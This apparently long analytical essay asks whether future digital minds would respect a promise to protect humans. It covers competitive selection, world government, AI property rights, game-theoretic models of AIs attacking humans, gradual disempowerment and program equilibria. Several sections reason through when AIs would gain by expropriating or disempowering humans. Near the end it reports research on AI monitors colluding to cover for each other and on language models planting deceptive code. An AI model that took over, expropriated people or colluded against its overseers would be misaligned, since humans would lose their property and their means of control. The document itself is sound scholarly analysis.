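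The strategy-stealing assumption fails when some values have an inherent advantage, because one side has a strategy that the other can't copy without giving up something it cares about. Coordination doesn't solve this problem, because the side with the advantage would lose by giving it up. Carlsmith offers several examples, and the table shows how they apply to lineages that protect humans.

| Rival's advantage | What it could mean for lineages that protect humans |
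|---|---|
| Valuing growth for its own sake | Rivals burn resources that the protectors want to keep |
| No moral constraints | Rivals lie, steal and break contracts whenever it pays |
| Tolerance of harmful methods | The most competitive strategy involves suffering or tyranny, and the protectors refuse to use it |
| Nothing fragile to protect | Only the protectors have to defend biological people |
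| Indifference to value drift | Rivals save the cost of checking their successors |
| More persuasive values | Rivals win over the protectors' own members |
| Less reflection or caution | Rivals act while the protectors are still deliberating, even if acting is a mistake by the rivals' own standards |

Carlsmith admits that he cheats a little by picking whichever rival suits each example. A real rival might have moral constraints of its own, or someone fragile to look after. Some possible set of values probably has a competitive advantage over one's own, but a rival with those values may never appear. He also notes that competitors may not fall into a single ranking, just as a shark beats a gorilla in water but loses to it on land.

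### What protectors can't put off

A digital mind can keep backups on several planets, but a human has only one body, which needs air, food and a narrow range of temperatures. A lineage that protects humans must therefore defend places that a rival could abandon, and it can't use weapons that would poison the air. Rivals could also threaten the humans to extract concessions, which would be pointless against a lineage that didn't care about humans. These burdens shrink with distance from the humans. If humans live in one well-defended star system while lineages compete for remote galaxies, protecting them needn't slow the ships at the frontier.

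Moral constraints can handicap an agent, because one that thinks theft is wrong can't put off being honest until it has won, while one that cares only about final results can be ruthless now and make up for it later. But a lineage that upholds the guarantee might also fall behind and take human property "temporarily", intending to repay it a million times over once the race is finished. Every upholder could reason this way in good faith, and humans would lose their protection in the meantime. To prevent this, upholders would have to treat the guarantee as a rule that applies now, whatever they expect to do with their winnings. Keeping rules sometimes helps an agent compete, because others prefer partners that don't cheat, but humans need the rule most when keeping it doesn't help.

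**Guarding against value drift.** A lineage that wants its successors to keep the promise has to test each redesign, and may have to reject a faster design that it can't understand. Carlsmith imagines a rival that lets its "mind children" value whatever they like. Shulman pointed out that computers can prevent copying errors by comparing redundant copies, but this doesn't reveal whether a mind has changed its views through learning. If guarding against drift slowed growth by 1%, the careful lineage would end up a little less than half as large as a rival that started at the same size, after expansion through the whole reachable universe.

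The careless lineage doesn't advance its own values in the long run, since its descendants may not hold any of them. But humans would still have to live with whatever values resulted.

### Rivals that want power for its own sake

Carlsmith's hardest case is agents with power-maximising values. He called them "locusts", but in the discussion after his talk he regretted using a word that made them sound like pests.

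Bargaining can fail when one side cares only about speed. Suppose two equally strong lineages compete for a galaxy, and a race between them would burn a fifth of it. If both want to use the galaxy, each gets 40% by racing and 50% by agreeing not to, so both gain from an agreement. But if one cares only about reaching the next galaxy as soon as possible, it loses nothing it values by burning the fifth. Its rival could offer it a larger share in return for expanding more slowly, but it would refuse because it doesn't want to slow down. If the rival slowed down first to set an example, the lineage that wants speed would just pull ahead.

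A power-maximiser that wanted to own as much as possible in total, however long it took, would also regret the burnt fifth, so it could strike a deal. Threats might work on power-maximisers with other goals. If a much stronger coalition promised to destroy any lineage that broke the speed limit, even a lineage that loved speed would obey for as long as it expected to lose the fight. But the coalition would have to stay stronger and keep watching indefinitely.

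Carlsmith thinks lineages of minds could drift partway towards maximising power without anybody designing a pure power-maximiser, because a mind that values money or growth slightly more for its own sake may compete slightly better. He mentions the philosopher Nick Land, who thinks capitalism already tends in this direction.

Shulman doubted this because sending the first probes would require a huge mobilization of resources, and replication for its own sake isn't an exciting cause to rally people around. Strategy stealing also weakens selection for loving growth. If patient lineages of every kind already grow nearly as fast as they can, loving growth adds almost no speed. Selection would be strongest in a population whose members spent freely from the start, including on generous support for humans.

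A universe of power-maximisers might not be as empty as it sounds. They would need science, spaceships and a great deal of intelligence, and Carlsmith thinks it is an open question whether consciousness comes with these. Some people hope that love and friendship would also survive, because cooperation is useful. Carlsmith grants that this may be partly true, but observes that people aren't nice to the weak, and humans would be weak in such a universe.

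### Three ways to stop unwanted competition

If nobody can bargain with a rival that has an inherent advantage, the remaining option is to prevent it from arising or growing. Carlsmith mentions bans on creating certain minds, and limits on reproduction, space settlement and military power. Something would have to enforce these everywhere, and the usual candidate is Bostrom's singleton. By his definition, a singleton must be able to prevent threats to its own supremacy and control the main features of its territory, including taxation and how the territory is divided. It could be a democracy, a dictatorship, a single AI or a set of global norms that includes effective means of enforcement.

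Guive Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* defines an "evolutionary future" as one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. Such a future need not be bad. Assadi's historical example is farming, which fed more people per acre than hunting and gathering. Farmers were often sicker and worse fed than foragers, but they displaced them because there were more farmers.

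Assadi argues that an evolutionary future is unavoidable unless at least one of three conditions holds: a world government, strong multilateral coordination, or a strong advantage for defenders over attackers. Each could prevent an evolutionary future, though none of them would be certain to. This gives a lower bound on its probability:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

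As a made-up example, someone who put these three probabilities at 80%, 70% and 50% would have to put the chance of an evolutionary future at 28% or more. Someone could dismiss the possibility only if they were very confident that at least one of the conditions will hold.

A world government could ban practices that win competitions but that nobody wants. It might form gradually as states gave up powers, or one country might conquer the rest after a spurt of economic growth. Assadi notes that Britain went from about 1% of the world economy to about 15% through the Industrial Revolution, and a similar leap by a country that starts at 15% could make it dominant. The government would then have to last, and even a million years is a tiny fraction of the time that Earth will remain habitable.

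In multilateral coordination, competitors police one another, as fishers in the Turkish town of Alanya did in the 1970s. They limited the number of licences, divided the water into numbered spots, drew lots for them and moved along one spot each day. Anyone who cheated took someone else's spot, and that person had good reason to object. The guarantee lacks this feature, because a lineage that encroaches on human property harms humans, who may be too slow and weak to object effectively, and does not take another lineage's place.

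Guive Assadi doubts that advanced AI systems will coordinate as easily as many writers expect. Those writers argue that AIs could show one another their code and rewrite themselves to make promises binding. But if they resemble today's machine-learning systems, inspecting their code may reveal no more than a brain scan would. Assadi also cites a 2015 contest to write software for verifying that a country was dismantling its nuclear warheads. Entries had to look honest to expert readers while secretly approving fakes. The winning program altered how much of the data it analysed, so that an object with very little nuclear material could pass as a warhead. Builders of AI systems meant to enforce treaties would be tempted to hide similar cheats. In the podcast interview *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future* (Hear This Idea), he still thinks AI systems have a better chance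 than humans of making verifiable commitments, because we know that human minds are hard to read and don't yet know whether future AIs will be.

A strong defensive advantage makes coordination unnecessary, since each group can ignore its competitors and live as it likes. Some hunter-gatherers on remote islands had this kind of protection from farming societies until ships could reach them. A lineage could compete hard until it was secure and then turn to what it values, much as Shulman suggested. One commenter on Carlsmith's talk put the chance that defence will dominate in space at about 80%. Carlsmith is struck by how confident people are about the outcome of space warfare.

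A defensive advantage would keep humans safe from outsiders if they live in the territory of a lineage that keeps its promise, but it would also prevent outsiders from rescuing humans in the territory of a lineage that breaks it.

### Tyranny and stagnation

All of this assumes that whoever ends the competition does so for the right reasons. The economist Bryan Caplan, whom Assadi quotes, fears a totalitarian world state mainly because it could be so stable. Its rulers and subjects would have no outside world to compare it with, and it could stagnate without falling behind anyone. Stagnation might even help it last, since rulers can ban all change more easily than they can work out which changes threaten them.

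The economist Robin Hanson worries that a world government with no rivals to replace it might decay with age, as organisms, firms, legal systems and software all seem to. Carlsmith compares the attempt to keep rivals small to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children because of a prophecy that they would overthrow him. He thinks the best futures probably require restraints on power-maximising values, but warns that people who campaign for restraints imagine their favourite version and may get a much worse one.

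Under a singleton, the protection of humans would depend entirely on one agent. If that agent had only a 0.1% chance of abandoning humans each century, the chance that it protected them throughout 100,000 years would be about 37%. With many independent lineages, some would abandon humans sooner, but no single lineage could end the protection everywhere by doing so.

Assadi adds that preventing an evolutionary future may be hard. The more one believes that competition drives history, the less one should expect anyone to succeed in stopping it. He thinks it may be more promising to promote multilateral coordination than world government.

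### Hanson's case for letting values change

Hanson rejects the premise that today's values need protecting from the future. People can now hold odd beliefs and have small families because wealth has been growing faster than population, and he calls this era a "dreamtime" that is unlikely to last. Once growth slows, he expects selection to strengthen again and values that don't help their holders survive and multiply to fade.

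He also thinks that people should accept much of this. Earlier generations would have hated many modern values, but few people today wish their ancestors had been able to stop them. Our own values came from the same process of adaptation. He regards AIs as descendants of humanity that will inherit much from the culture that made them, and he asks why people who tolerate change in their biological descendants should forbid it in AIs. Preventing change would take a degree of global control that he fears more than the change. In recent years he has argued that weak selection is already letting human cultures drift into habits that threaten their survival, so they need more adaptation.

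These are good reasons not to freeze a whole civilization's values, but they carry less weight against a promise to living people. Medieval peasants aren't here to suffer from our rejection of their values, but the humans who hold the guarantee would share the world with the minds that rejected it. We should also expect those who inherit the world to approve of how it changed, though the foragers whom farmers drove off their land might have judged the change differently. Hanson still expects shared property law to keep digital minds from robbing humans, whatever those minds value.

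### What the models leave out

Most of these arguments treat a lineage as a single agent with fixed goals and a separate ability to pursue them. Carlsmith relies on this picture but has doubts about it. A lineage might contain factions, and if it behaved like a power-maximiser for a billion years, it could become one, with no members who remember why it was saving resources. Planning ahead also requires predicting the effects of one's choices. Assadi sets aside whether anyone could do this well enough to choose a distant future, and he ignores competition with civilizations from other planets.

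Humans hardly act in these models. They appear as a burden on their protectors or a target for rivals' threats. In practice, though, humans might start out owning most of the world's property, controlling its courts and writing the contracts under which the first digital minds work.

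## Economic and legal models: whether human property would be respected

If humans start out owning most things, their safety might not depend on anyone's goodwill. Most people leave their neighbours' cars alone even if they don't love their neighbours, because they all rely on the same police, courts and insurers and would be worse off if anybody could take a car. Several writers think digital minds might respect human property for the same kind of reason. If they're right, human property could stay protected even if digital minds came to have different values.

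### Retirees among emulations

*The Age of Em* (Hanson 2016) describes an economy of brain emulations, or ems, in which almost all wages fall to within about a factor of four of the cost of the worker's hardware. Humans live on capital rather than wages, at the margin of em society. Hanson compares them to today's retirees, whom other people rarely kill or rob.

He expects the human share of wealth to fall while total human wealth rises fast, because the em economy might double every few weeks. Suppose it doubles every four weeks, while human wealth, after living expenses, doubles every five. After a year humans are about 1,350 times as rich as before, but their share of all wealth has fallen to a sixth of what it was, and after two years to a thirty-seventh.

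Hanson argues, in a passage quoted by a critical review on the economics website Econlib (2016), that ems may be reluctant to rob or kill humans if both rely on the same legal, financial and political systems, or closely connected ones, and if ems keep many direct social ties to humans. The same registry would then record a human's flat and an em firm's factory, and the same court would rule on the human's title and the firm's disputes. Anyone who made those institutions ignore a valid claim would show every other claimant that it could happen to them. The reviewer thinks this argument is "much weaker than it looks", and it does rest on two very uncertain conditions. Hanson seems aware of this, since he recommends mixing human and em institutions.

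Hanson's *Prefer Law To Values* had made the general case in 2009. It compares living among far more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in, where it matters less what the locals want than whether they are law-abiding enough to respect a foreigner's savings. Hanson adds that the robots must keep the peace among themselves with the same law they use with humans. The 0.01% guarantee doesn't obviously meet this condition, because digital minds could repeal a special statute for humans without changing any rule they use themselves. By Hanson's reasoning, humans would be safer holding ordinary shares and land titles.

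Ems would also have a stake in how retirees fare. Hanson expects an em's mind to become inflexible after a few subjective centuries, so that it must retire and live on its savings. But he roughly estimates that the whole em era might last only a year or two of calendar time, and he warns that instability in em civilization would limit the lifespans of both slow-running retirees and humans.

He has found this reasoning hard to get across. After speaking to about 70 retired people, he wrote in *Retiring Humans*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, that many still thought only empathy stops others from killing retirees and taking their property. A commenter doubted that humans would be safe, because robots could easily tell who belongs to their own group and coordinate to rob every human and nobody else.

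### Property as the arrangement everyone expects

Assadi tries to answer that objection in *The case for AI property rights*. He proposes giving AIs the right to earn wages, own things and make contracts, so that they would lose something if property law collapsed. The proposal is for future systems with lasting goals, not today's.

Assadi's argument starts from the idea of a focal point, an arrangement that people settle on because each expects the others to. Two friends who lose each other in a railway station may both go to the main clock, though neither cares about clocks. Assadi thinks secure property works the same way and doesn't require affection, shared values or a balance of military power. He points out that hunter-gatherers have much weaker property rights than any modern society and sometimes killed skilled hunters who wouldn't share, so he doubts that respect for property is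 a human instinct that AIs would lack.

Assadi's main illustration is Alaska, whose non-federal property is worth roughly a trillion dollars. The other 49 states could amend the constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and would win a war over it. Some Americans would object out of concern for Alaskans, but Assadi thinks the bigger deterrent is that owners elsewhere would fear being next and stop investing, which would leave less for anyone to buy.

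Assadi cites Soviet Russia as evidence, where the state nationalized industry without compensation between 1918 and 1921. In *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, a February 2026 episode of Daniel Filan's podcast AXRP, he said that industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%. Russia was also in a civil war, so the figures can't isolate the effect of the seizures. The Bolsheviks also took property from people who were running the farms and factories, which is different from taking it from people who produce nothing.

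Assadi argues that the fear would spread even then. If a coalition of AIs robbed humans, each AI outside the coalition, and perhaps some inside it, would have to consider whether it would be robbed next. This worry would deter even an AI with no kind feelings. An AI that wanted only paperclips could work, invest and buy paperclips, and might expect to get more of them that way than by gambling on a revolution.

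All this assumes that AIs wouldn't do better by switching to another focal point, and Assadi considers three alternatives. One is property rights for only a single superintelligent AI, which would have nobody to reassure. He thinks this could arise if AI systems improved their own software at an accelerating rate, which requires each doubling of cumulative research effort to more than double the software's efficiency. He puts the chance of this acceleration at 5–10%, partly because it would have to happen with a fixed stock of chips and without fresh data from the outside world.

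Another concern is that AIs with superhuman powers of coordination could create a property system that protects only themselves. Assadi replies that a man selling ice cream on a beach may never understand how Amazon organizes itself, yet Amazon doesn't rob him. But Amazon and the vendor share a legal system, and Assadi concedes that meetings between very unequal societies without a shared one, as in Tasmania, have gone far worse. He therefore thinks humans are safer if AIs join human institutions gradually than if a powerful AI society appears suddenly.

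The remaining possibility, raised by the commenter, is that AIs would get property because they are AIs. Assadi answers that people can be divided in countless ways and that most divisions don't lead to war. He sees no reason for the line to fall between AIs and humans instead of between mixed coalitions. But he thinks enslaving AIs would create that division, and he notes that slave revolts have ended in indiscriminate massacres of free people.

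### Obsolete minds, sudden leaps and smaller thefts

Filan questioned whether AIs would respect human property, since property is useful because it gets productive agents to produce. If humans produce nothing, AIs could take property only from the useless, and no useful AI would have reason to worry. Assadi replied that most useful AIs will be useless one day. Suppose there are weak, middling and strong AIs, and the weak ones have savings. When better models replace them, they will be in the same position as humans, so they have good reason to oppose a rule against idle owners.

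The reply holds only if minds keep becoming obsolete. Filan wondered whether engineers might design minds that they could keep upgrading forever, which would be much harder with human brains. Assadi suggested that humans might be upgradable too, and that changing fashions could make a mind obsolete even after scientific discoveries had ended. He admitted that this was speculative.

Filan also noted that people don't trade with ants, and suggested that AIs might develop coordination as far beyond human commerce as commerce is beyond ants. Assadi considered ants a special case because nobody can explain a trade to them, whereas humans would keep whatever kinds of trade they could still understand. AIs that made one such leap in coordination would also have to fear the AIs that made the next. But Filan pointed out that the leaps must end somewhere, and that the AIs that made the last one would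 have no successors to fear.

Assadi worries less about partial theft, and his argument supports the guarantee least there. He granted that limited expropriation can be rational, and said that Thomas Jefferson's plan to press Native American nations into giving up most of their land made economic sense, though he didn't say it was just. He also expects wars and some confiscation. Humans might survive losing 10% of their property, but if that happened once a century, after 1,000 years they would have 35% of what they would otherwise have owned, and after 10,000 years about 0.003%.

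Small thefts could also set off larger ones. Filan imagined that each AI has a 0.5% chance of attempting an expropriation, and that the first success makes the next attempt more tempting. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one AI tries is 39% among 100 AIs and over 99% among 1,000. Assadi found this "somewhat concerning" and hoped that AIs would police one another. He guessed that the overall risk of something like human extinction or enslavement is 5–10% if AIs have property rights, and perhaps twice that if they don't.

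### A game in which both sides attack

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), law professor Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein reach a similar proposal with a different argument. They treat humans and AIs as two players in a game. Each can either attack, which means trying to permanently disempower the other, or ignore the other and pursue its own goals. Under current law, an AI is its owner's property, so the owner may delete or retrain it whenever its goals differ from the owner's. The table gives the AIs' payoff first in each cell.

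| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AIs ignore** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

If humans attack, the AIs get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If humans ignore the AIs, the AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. Attacking is therefore better for the AIs whatever humans do, and the same holds for humans. This makes the game a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although both would get 3,000 if they ignored each other. The result depends on the order of the payoffs rather than their exact values, and that order reflects an assumption that attackers have the advantage over defenders.

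Salib and Goldstein first test a law that only forbids humans to delete AIs, and find it fragile. Suppose that under this law AIs get 1,500 for obeying and humans get 3,500 for putting them to work. Neither side then gains by changing its behavior. But AIs must get more than the 1,000 that war would bring them, and humans more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving AIs alone, so the two sides need more than 4,000 to divide. If a one-sided attack yielded 3,999 instead of 5,000, no division would work. AIs would also doubt the promise not to delete them, because humans would lose by keeping it. The guarantee to humans has the same weakness with the roles reversed, because the stronger side would lose by keeping it and gain nothing in return.

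Courts can enforce contracts that benefit both sides, such as one in which an AI designs a vaccine in exchange for computing time. They can't enforce a promise not to destroy humanity, because a breach would leave no court to sue in. In the model, each sale earns each side 3 units, and the two can keep trading as long as neither attacks. After 1,667 sales, each side has earned more than the 5,000 units it could have gained by a surprise attack. Property rights and the right to sue for damage make the contracts worth having.

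The model leaves out impatience. If each sale has more than a 0.06% chance of being the last, the expected gains never reach 5,000. At one sale a week, the 1,667 sales would take 32 years, or 32,000 years of thought at a speed-up factor of 1,000. At that rate of sales, a player that discounts the future by slightly more than 3% a year would do better to attack. Even for patient players, lasting trade and mutual attack are both stable outcomes, and which one they reach depends on what each expects the other to do.

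Trade also requires humans to have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein think humans could keep selling their labor for a surprisingly long time, because even an AI that does everything better than humans might hire them. An AI short of chips could pay people in food or medicine to maintain its servers and keep its chips for more valuable work. But an AI short of energy, which humans also need, would rather seize the power supply and "let humans starve in the dark". They accept that their scheme fails once humans have nothing to offer.

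They would also deny AIs an unsupervised right to copy themselves, since a population of cooperating copies could upset the balance between the players. The digital minds in the century-long example already copy freely and do all the work, so this game is relevant to the early decades, when digital minds and humans still need each other. Assadi's argument is meant to apply after that.

### Losing property without a theft

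The models so far are mostly about dramatic breaches. Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that humans could lose their influence without one, and without any AI plotting against them. Economies, states and cultures serve people partly because people control them through votes and spending, and partly because they need people to work, pay taxes and fight. As AI takes over those roles, these systems stop needing people, and people's control over them weakens. The losses reinforce one another, since those with more wealth can shape politics and culture, which in turn affect who becomes wealthy.

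Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, applied a similar worry to ownership in the essay *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2025). An owner who can't understand or supervise the people running a business depends on them, even though the owner still has legal title. If AIs run the companies, advise the courts and staff the government, humans' property rights depend on how the AIs apply the rules.

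An owner could lose out without anyone breaking the law. Suppose humans own half of a company that rewards its digital managers each year with new shares equal to 2% of those already in existence. After a century, humans would own about 7%. Selling the new shares at a fair price would also lower the human percentage, but the company would receive payment for them. Hanson expects this harmless kind of decline, and the two kinds may be hard to tell apart from outside.

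Taxes can do the same. If human wealth earns 5% a year and humans spend 3%, it grows by 2% a year and is about seven times as large after a century. Suppose a legislature elected by digital minds adds a 3% yearly tax on the wealth of anyone who has never worked in the digital economy. Human wealth then shrinks by 1% a year, and after a century humans have about a twentieth of what they would have had without the tax. The courts and banks work normally throughout. Retired digital minds are exempt because they have worked, so they have little reason to feel threatened.

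The focal-point argument has a serious problem, because a secure property system doesn't make every class of owner or asset secure. Assadi himself stresses that property law in the Roman Republic differed from that of Song China or modern America. Property as an institution was secure in all three. He also mentions that people once owned slaves and no longer do. Abolition eliminated an entire category of property while the rest of the system continued. His own plan would do something similar to companies' ownership of their AIs.

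The arguments published in 2026 only partly answer this. Assadi told Filan that he expects AIs to own most property whatever humans do, because they will earn more and invest it. In his view, humans' shrinking share gives AIs no reason to fight them and so isn't the catastrophe people fear. He also expects AIs' values to drift from what their makers intended, and wants property law in place for when that happens. Salib and Goldstein observe that governments rarely impose crushing taxes on foreign companies or immigrants, even those who can't vote, because such taxes would destroy the gains from dealing with them. But that incentive protects people who bring in trade, and a population living entirely on rents brings in very little.

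### One faction strong enough to act alone

Filan and Assadi briefly discussed a case worth working through. Suppose the strongest digital minds do 60% of all work and will never become obsolete, weaker ones do 40%, and humans do none. Total yearly output is 100 units, of which humans receive 0.01 units as income from their property. The strongest minds could take that property without anyone's help, and the question is whether they should.

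The strongest minds gain 0.01 units by taking the humans' share. If the weaker minds become afraid and withhold just 1% of their work, output falls by 0.4 units, forty times the gain. Even a 0.025% reduction in their work would cancel the gain if the strongest minds bore the whole loss. A small human share therefore gives humans some protection, because even a slight disruption can outweigh the gain from taking it. Earlier, when humans might still receive 30 units, the weaker minds would have to withhold three-quarters of their work to make the theft unprofitable.

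Whether the weaker minds withhold anything depends on what they think the theft means.

| | If they expect more groups to be next | If they expect it to stop at humans |
|---|---|---|
| **Weaker minds** | Hide their savings, ask for higher pay or strike | Keep working, perhaps for a cut of the proceeds |
| **Strongest minds** | Foresee the disruption and leave humans alone | Foresee no disruption and take the property |
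| **Humans** | Keep what they own | Lose it, with nobody to defend them |

Either column can sustain itself. In the left-hand column, each weaker mind reacts only to protect its own savings, so the minds don't need to care about humans or organize a punishment. In the right-hand column, they have no reason to react because they are confident that expropriation will stop at biological humans. A campaign to persuade weaker minds that humans are a special case could therefore do more harm than a new weapon.

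Filan objected that the strongest minds could also take the weaker ones' computers and run copies of themselves on them. Those computers do 40 units of work, 4,000 times the human income, so anyone who could easily seize them would gain little more by taking the human share. Assadi answered that computers are easier to destroy than land, so minds that expected an attack might destroy their own data centre and leave nothing to steal. He also thought that simple, repetitive jobs would always suit small minds, so the attackers would have to build new ones. Filan wasn't sure that valuable computers would stay so easy to destroy. Either way, the humans' safety in this case depends on the safety of the weaker minds that shield them.

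### What reputation and repeated dealing require

These arguments rely heavily on reputation. The thief loses because others judge its future conduct by its past conduct. This protects humans only if the others notice the theft and take it as a sign of how the thief treats owners in general. A 3% tax or a seizure in a distant colony may not alarm them.

Copying makes it harder to hold digital minds liable for theft. A lineage could let one fork take human property, then delete the fork and deny responsibility. Hanson expects ems to hold the whole clan, meaning all copies of one person, liable. A clan would then have a reputation to lose as long as any of its members wanted to do business. Editing weakens this safeguard, because a clan's record is a poor guide to how members will behave after their values have been changed.

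Repeated dealing matters as much. Salib and Goldstein's model requires a game with no known final round. A player that knew which sale was the last would have nothing to lose by attacking instead of trading, and its opponent, foreseeing this, would attack sooner. Assadi's model requires an endless supply of possible successors for the same reason.

He adds that his reasoning holds as long as AIs predict one another's behaviour from past behaviour. If digital minds could inspect each other's goals directly, the strongest could prove to the rest that it would rob humans but never them. The weaker minds would then have no reason to fear being robbed next. That fear would protect anyone else less as digital minds got better at making enforceable commitments to one another.

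## Game theory of binding commitments between digital minds

Enforceable commitments could also protect humans, if digital minds used them to bind one another to the guarantee. Humans have trouble making binding commitments because nobody can read a person's mind to check that a promise is sincere, and a contract is only as reliable as the court that enforces it.

Software offers other kinds of assurance. A program's code determines what it will do, so anyone who has the code can try to work out its behaviour before anything is at stake. A lineage could also hand over a copy of its negotiator, which the other side could test with a million staged temptations to break an agreement. Bostrom and Shulman add that a population of identical copies provides a great deal of data for predicting any one of them.

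### Programs that read each other

Suppose two lineages meet once, in a prisoner's dilemma. If both cooperate, each gets 3, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Two rational lineages that can't inspect each other both defect and get 1 each.

In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which each player submits a program instead of a move. Each program receives the other's code and then chooses a move. Two programs form a program equilibrium if neither player could gain by changing only their own program. His example is a program that cooperates if the other's code is an exact copy of its own and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, both cooperate and get 3 each. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects, and the player who switched gets at most 1.

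In *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time*, Fortnow summarizes Tennenholtz's general result that any payoffs giving each player at least what it could secure against a hostile opponent can be an equilibrium, even if the game is played only once. A later theorem by Adam Kalai, Ehud Kalai, Ehud Lehrer and Dov Samet (2010) covers a broader class of commitments than computer programs. Game theorists call such results folk theorems, after an older one about repeated games. In the older theorem, as *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* (2007) states it, patient players who meet repeatedly can sustain any payoffs in the same range.

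Players who can read each other's programs can therefore cooperate even if they meet only once. They don't need the patience that sustains cooperation in repeated games such as Salib and Goldstein's, where humans and AIs had to expect a long run of sales.

But the folk theorems only identify which outcomes could be stable, and there are many. In the worst of them, humans get only what they could secure if the digital minds turned on them. In Salib and Goldstein's game that payoff was 1,000, because humans could fight back. If digital minds could one day overpower humans at no risk, it would be close to zero, and an arrangement that left humans nothing would be as much an equilibrium as one that left them 0.01%.

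### Cooperation by proof

*Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that two copies of Tennenholtz's program defect against each other if one of them has even a trivial change, such as an added comment. Lineages that relied on this program while constantly forking and upgrading would keep defecting against each other, even if all of them sincerely upheld the same norm.

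Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, used proof instead of matching. Their program FairBot cooperates if it finds a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. No program can exploit FairBot as long as its proof system proves only true things. It's less obvious what happens when two FairBots meet, since each one's choice depends on the other's, and mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent.

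A 1955 theorem by the logician Martin Löb settles it. If a proof system can prove that a particular statement is true if it is provable, then the system can prove the statement itself. The argument for two FairBots goes as follows, where *A* means "the first FairBot cooperates" and *B* means "the second FairBot cooperates".

1. By the FairBots' code, *B* is true if *A* is provable, and *A* is true if *B* is provable.
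2. If "*A* and *B*" is provable, then so is each half, and by step 1 both halves are true.
3. The proof system can follow steps 1 and 2 itself, so it can prove that "*A* and *B*" would be true if it were provable.
4. By Löb's theorem, "*A* and *B*" is provable. Both FairBots find the proof and cooperate.

The two FairBots don't need the same code, or even the same programming language, to cooperate. That would suit lineages whose members have little in common besides a willingness to keep agreements.

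Humans would fare worse than digital minds with FairBot, which cooperates only if it can prove that the other side will cooperate with it. Nobody can write a proof about what a human brain will do, so FairBot would defect against a human, however trustworthy. Barasz and colleagues prefer a stricter program, PrudentBot, which also demands proof that the other side would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot but defects against anyone who cooperates unconditionally. Barasz and colleagues defend this with the example of a cold virus, which could mutate into something worse and predictably won't, yet nobody feels obliged to repay it by infecting friends. Humans who kept their side of a bargain whatever digital minds did would be in much the same position as the virus.

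### Cooperation by simulation

In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) introduces a program that needs no proofs. It cooperates outright with a small probability ε, say 5%, and otherwise simulates the other program playing against it and copies the result.

When two such programs meet, the first usually simulates the second, the simulated second usually simulates the first, and so on. At each level, the program has a 5% chance of cooperating without running another simulation, so the chain stops after 19 simulations on average. The innermost program cooperates, the one simulating it copies that move, and the copying continues up to the real game, where both players cooperate and get 3 each.

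Now suppose the other program cooperates with probability *q*. Oesterheld's program then cooperates with probability

*p* = ε + (1 − ε)*q*

and the average payoffs follow from the table of the game.

| Other program cooperates (*q*) | Oesterheld's program cooperates (*p*) | Other program's average payoff | Oesterheld's program's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 1.20 | 0.95 |
| 50% | 52.5% | 2.34 | 2.21 |
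| 100% | 100% | 3.00 | 3.00 |

A program that always defects gains a little from the 5%, but far less than it loses without the other side's cooperation. With these payoffs, always cooperating is the best reply whenever ε is below a third. Oesterheld compares his program to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move.

All this relies on the other program being unable to tell a simulation from the real game. If it could, it would cooperate in simulations and defect in the real game, earning almost 5. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* notes that the simulating program also doesn't generally work with three or more players, and offers a version that does.

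### Language models that read each other's code

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether language models could play such games. They first gave models 239 programs that people had written for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time with the programs' names disguised and 84% with every label in the code scrambled. The models did worse on programs that use randomness, as Oesterheld's does. Stronger models have appeared since, but a model that misjudged about one program in eight would be hard to trust as a treaty inspector.

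Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had copies of the model Kimi-K2 write programs to play against each other. Each match had ten stages of ten rounds, and before each new stage the agents saw their opponent's previous program and could rewrite their own. Some agents were told only to maximize their payoff, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive where it helped. The deceivers planted misleading code but didn't substantially outscore their opponents.

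In the prisoner's dilemma, a simulated population could end up mostly honest or mostly deceptive, depending on its starting mix. In a harder coin-collecting game on a grid, agents that simply maximized their payoff took over from every starting mix. The experiment only modestly supports program equilibrium, because the programs soon stopped reading each other's code during play. Variants of tit for tat did nearly as well.

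In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) used a more theoretical experiment to examine how much the players must know about one another. They simulated populations of eight simple programs, in which types that earned more became more common. When each program knew exactly which program it faced, every population ended in full cooperation. They then made this knowledge less certain, measuring transparency as the fraction of a program's uncertainty about its opponent that its information removed.

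Cooperation collapsed suddenly as transparency fell. When programs required 80% confidence before cooperating, every population cooperated fully at a transparency of 0.48, but at 0.47 every equilibrium was mutual defection. Programs that required certainty needed complete transparency to cooperate. The figures depend on the eight programs chosen, but selection favoured agreements that required some sacrifice to keep, because programs that cooperated only with cooperators earned more than cheats and so spread.

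Duclaux and colleagues treat this as a danger because they have in mind AI systems that monitor one another on behalf of humans, where cooperating means covering up for each other.

### Treaty bots

Real agreements contain terms such as "fair access" or "reasonable notice", which no proof search could settle. Bostrom and Shulman propose treaty bots to enforce agreements that depend on judgement, and they think many of these bots would need human-level intelligence or more. A treaty bot could uphold minority rights or a ban on war, but it could also uphold a tyranny.

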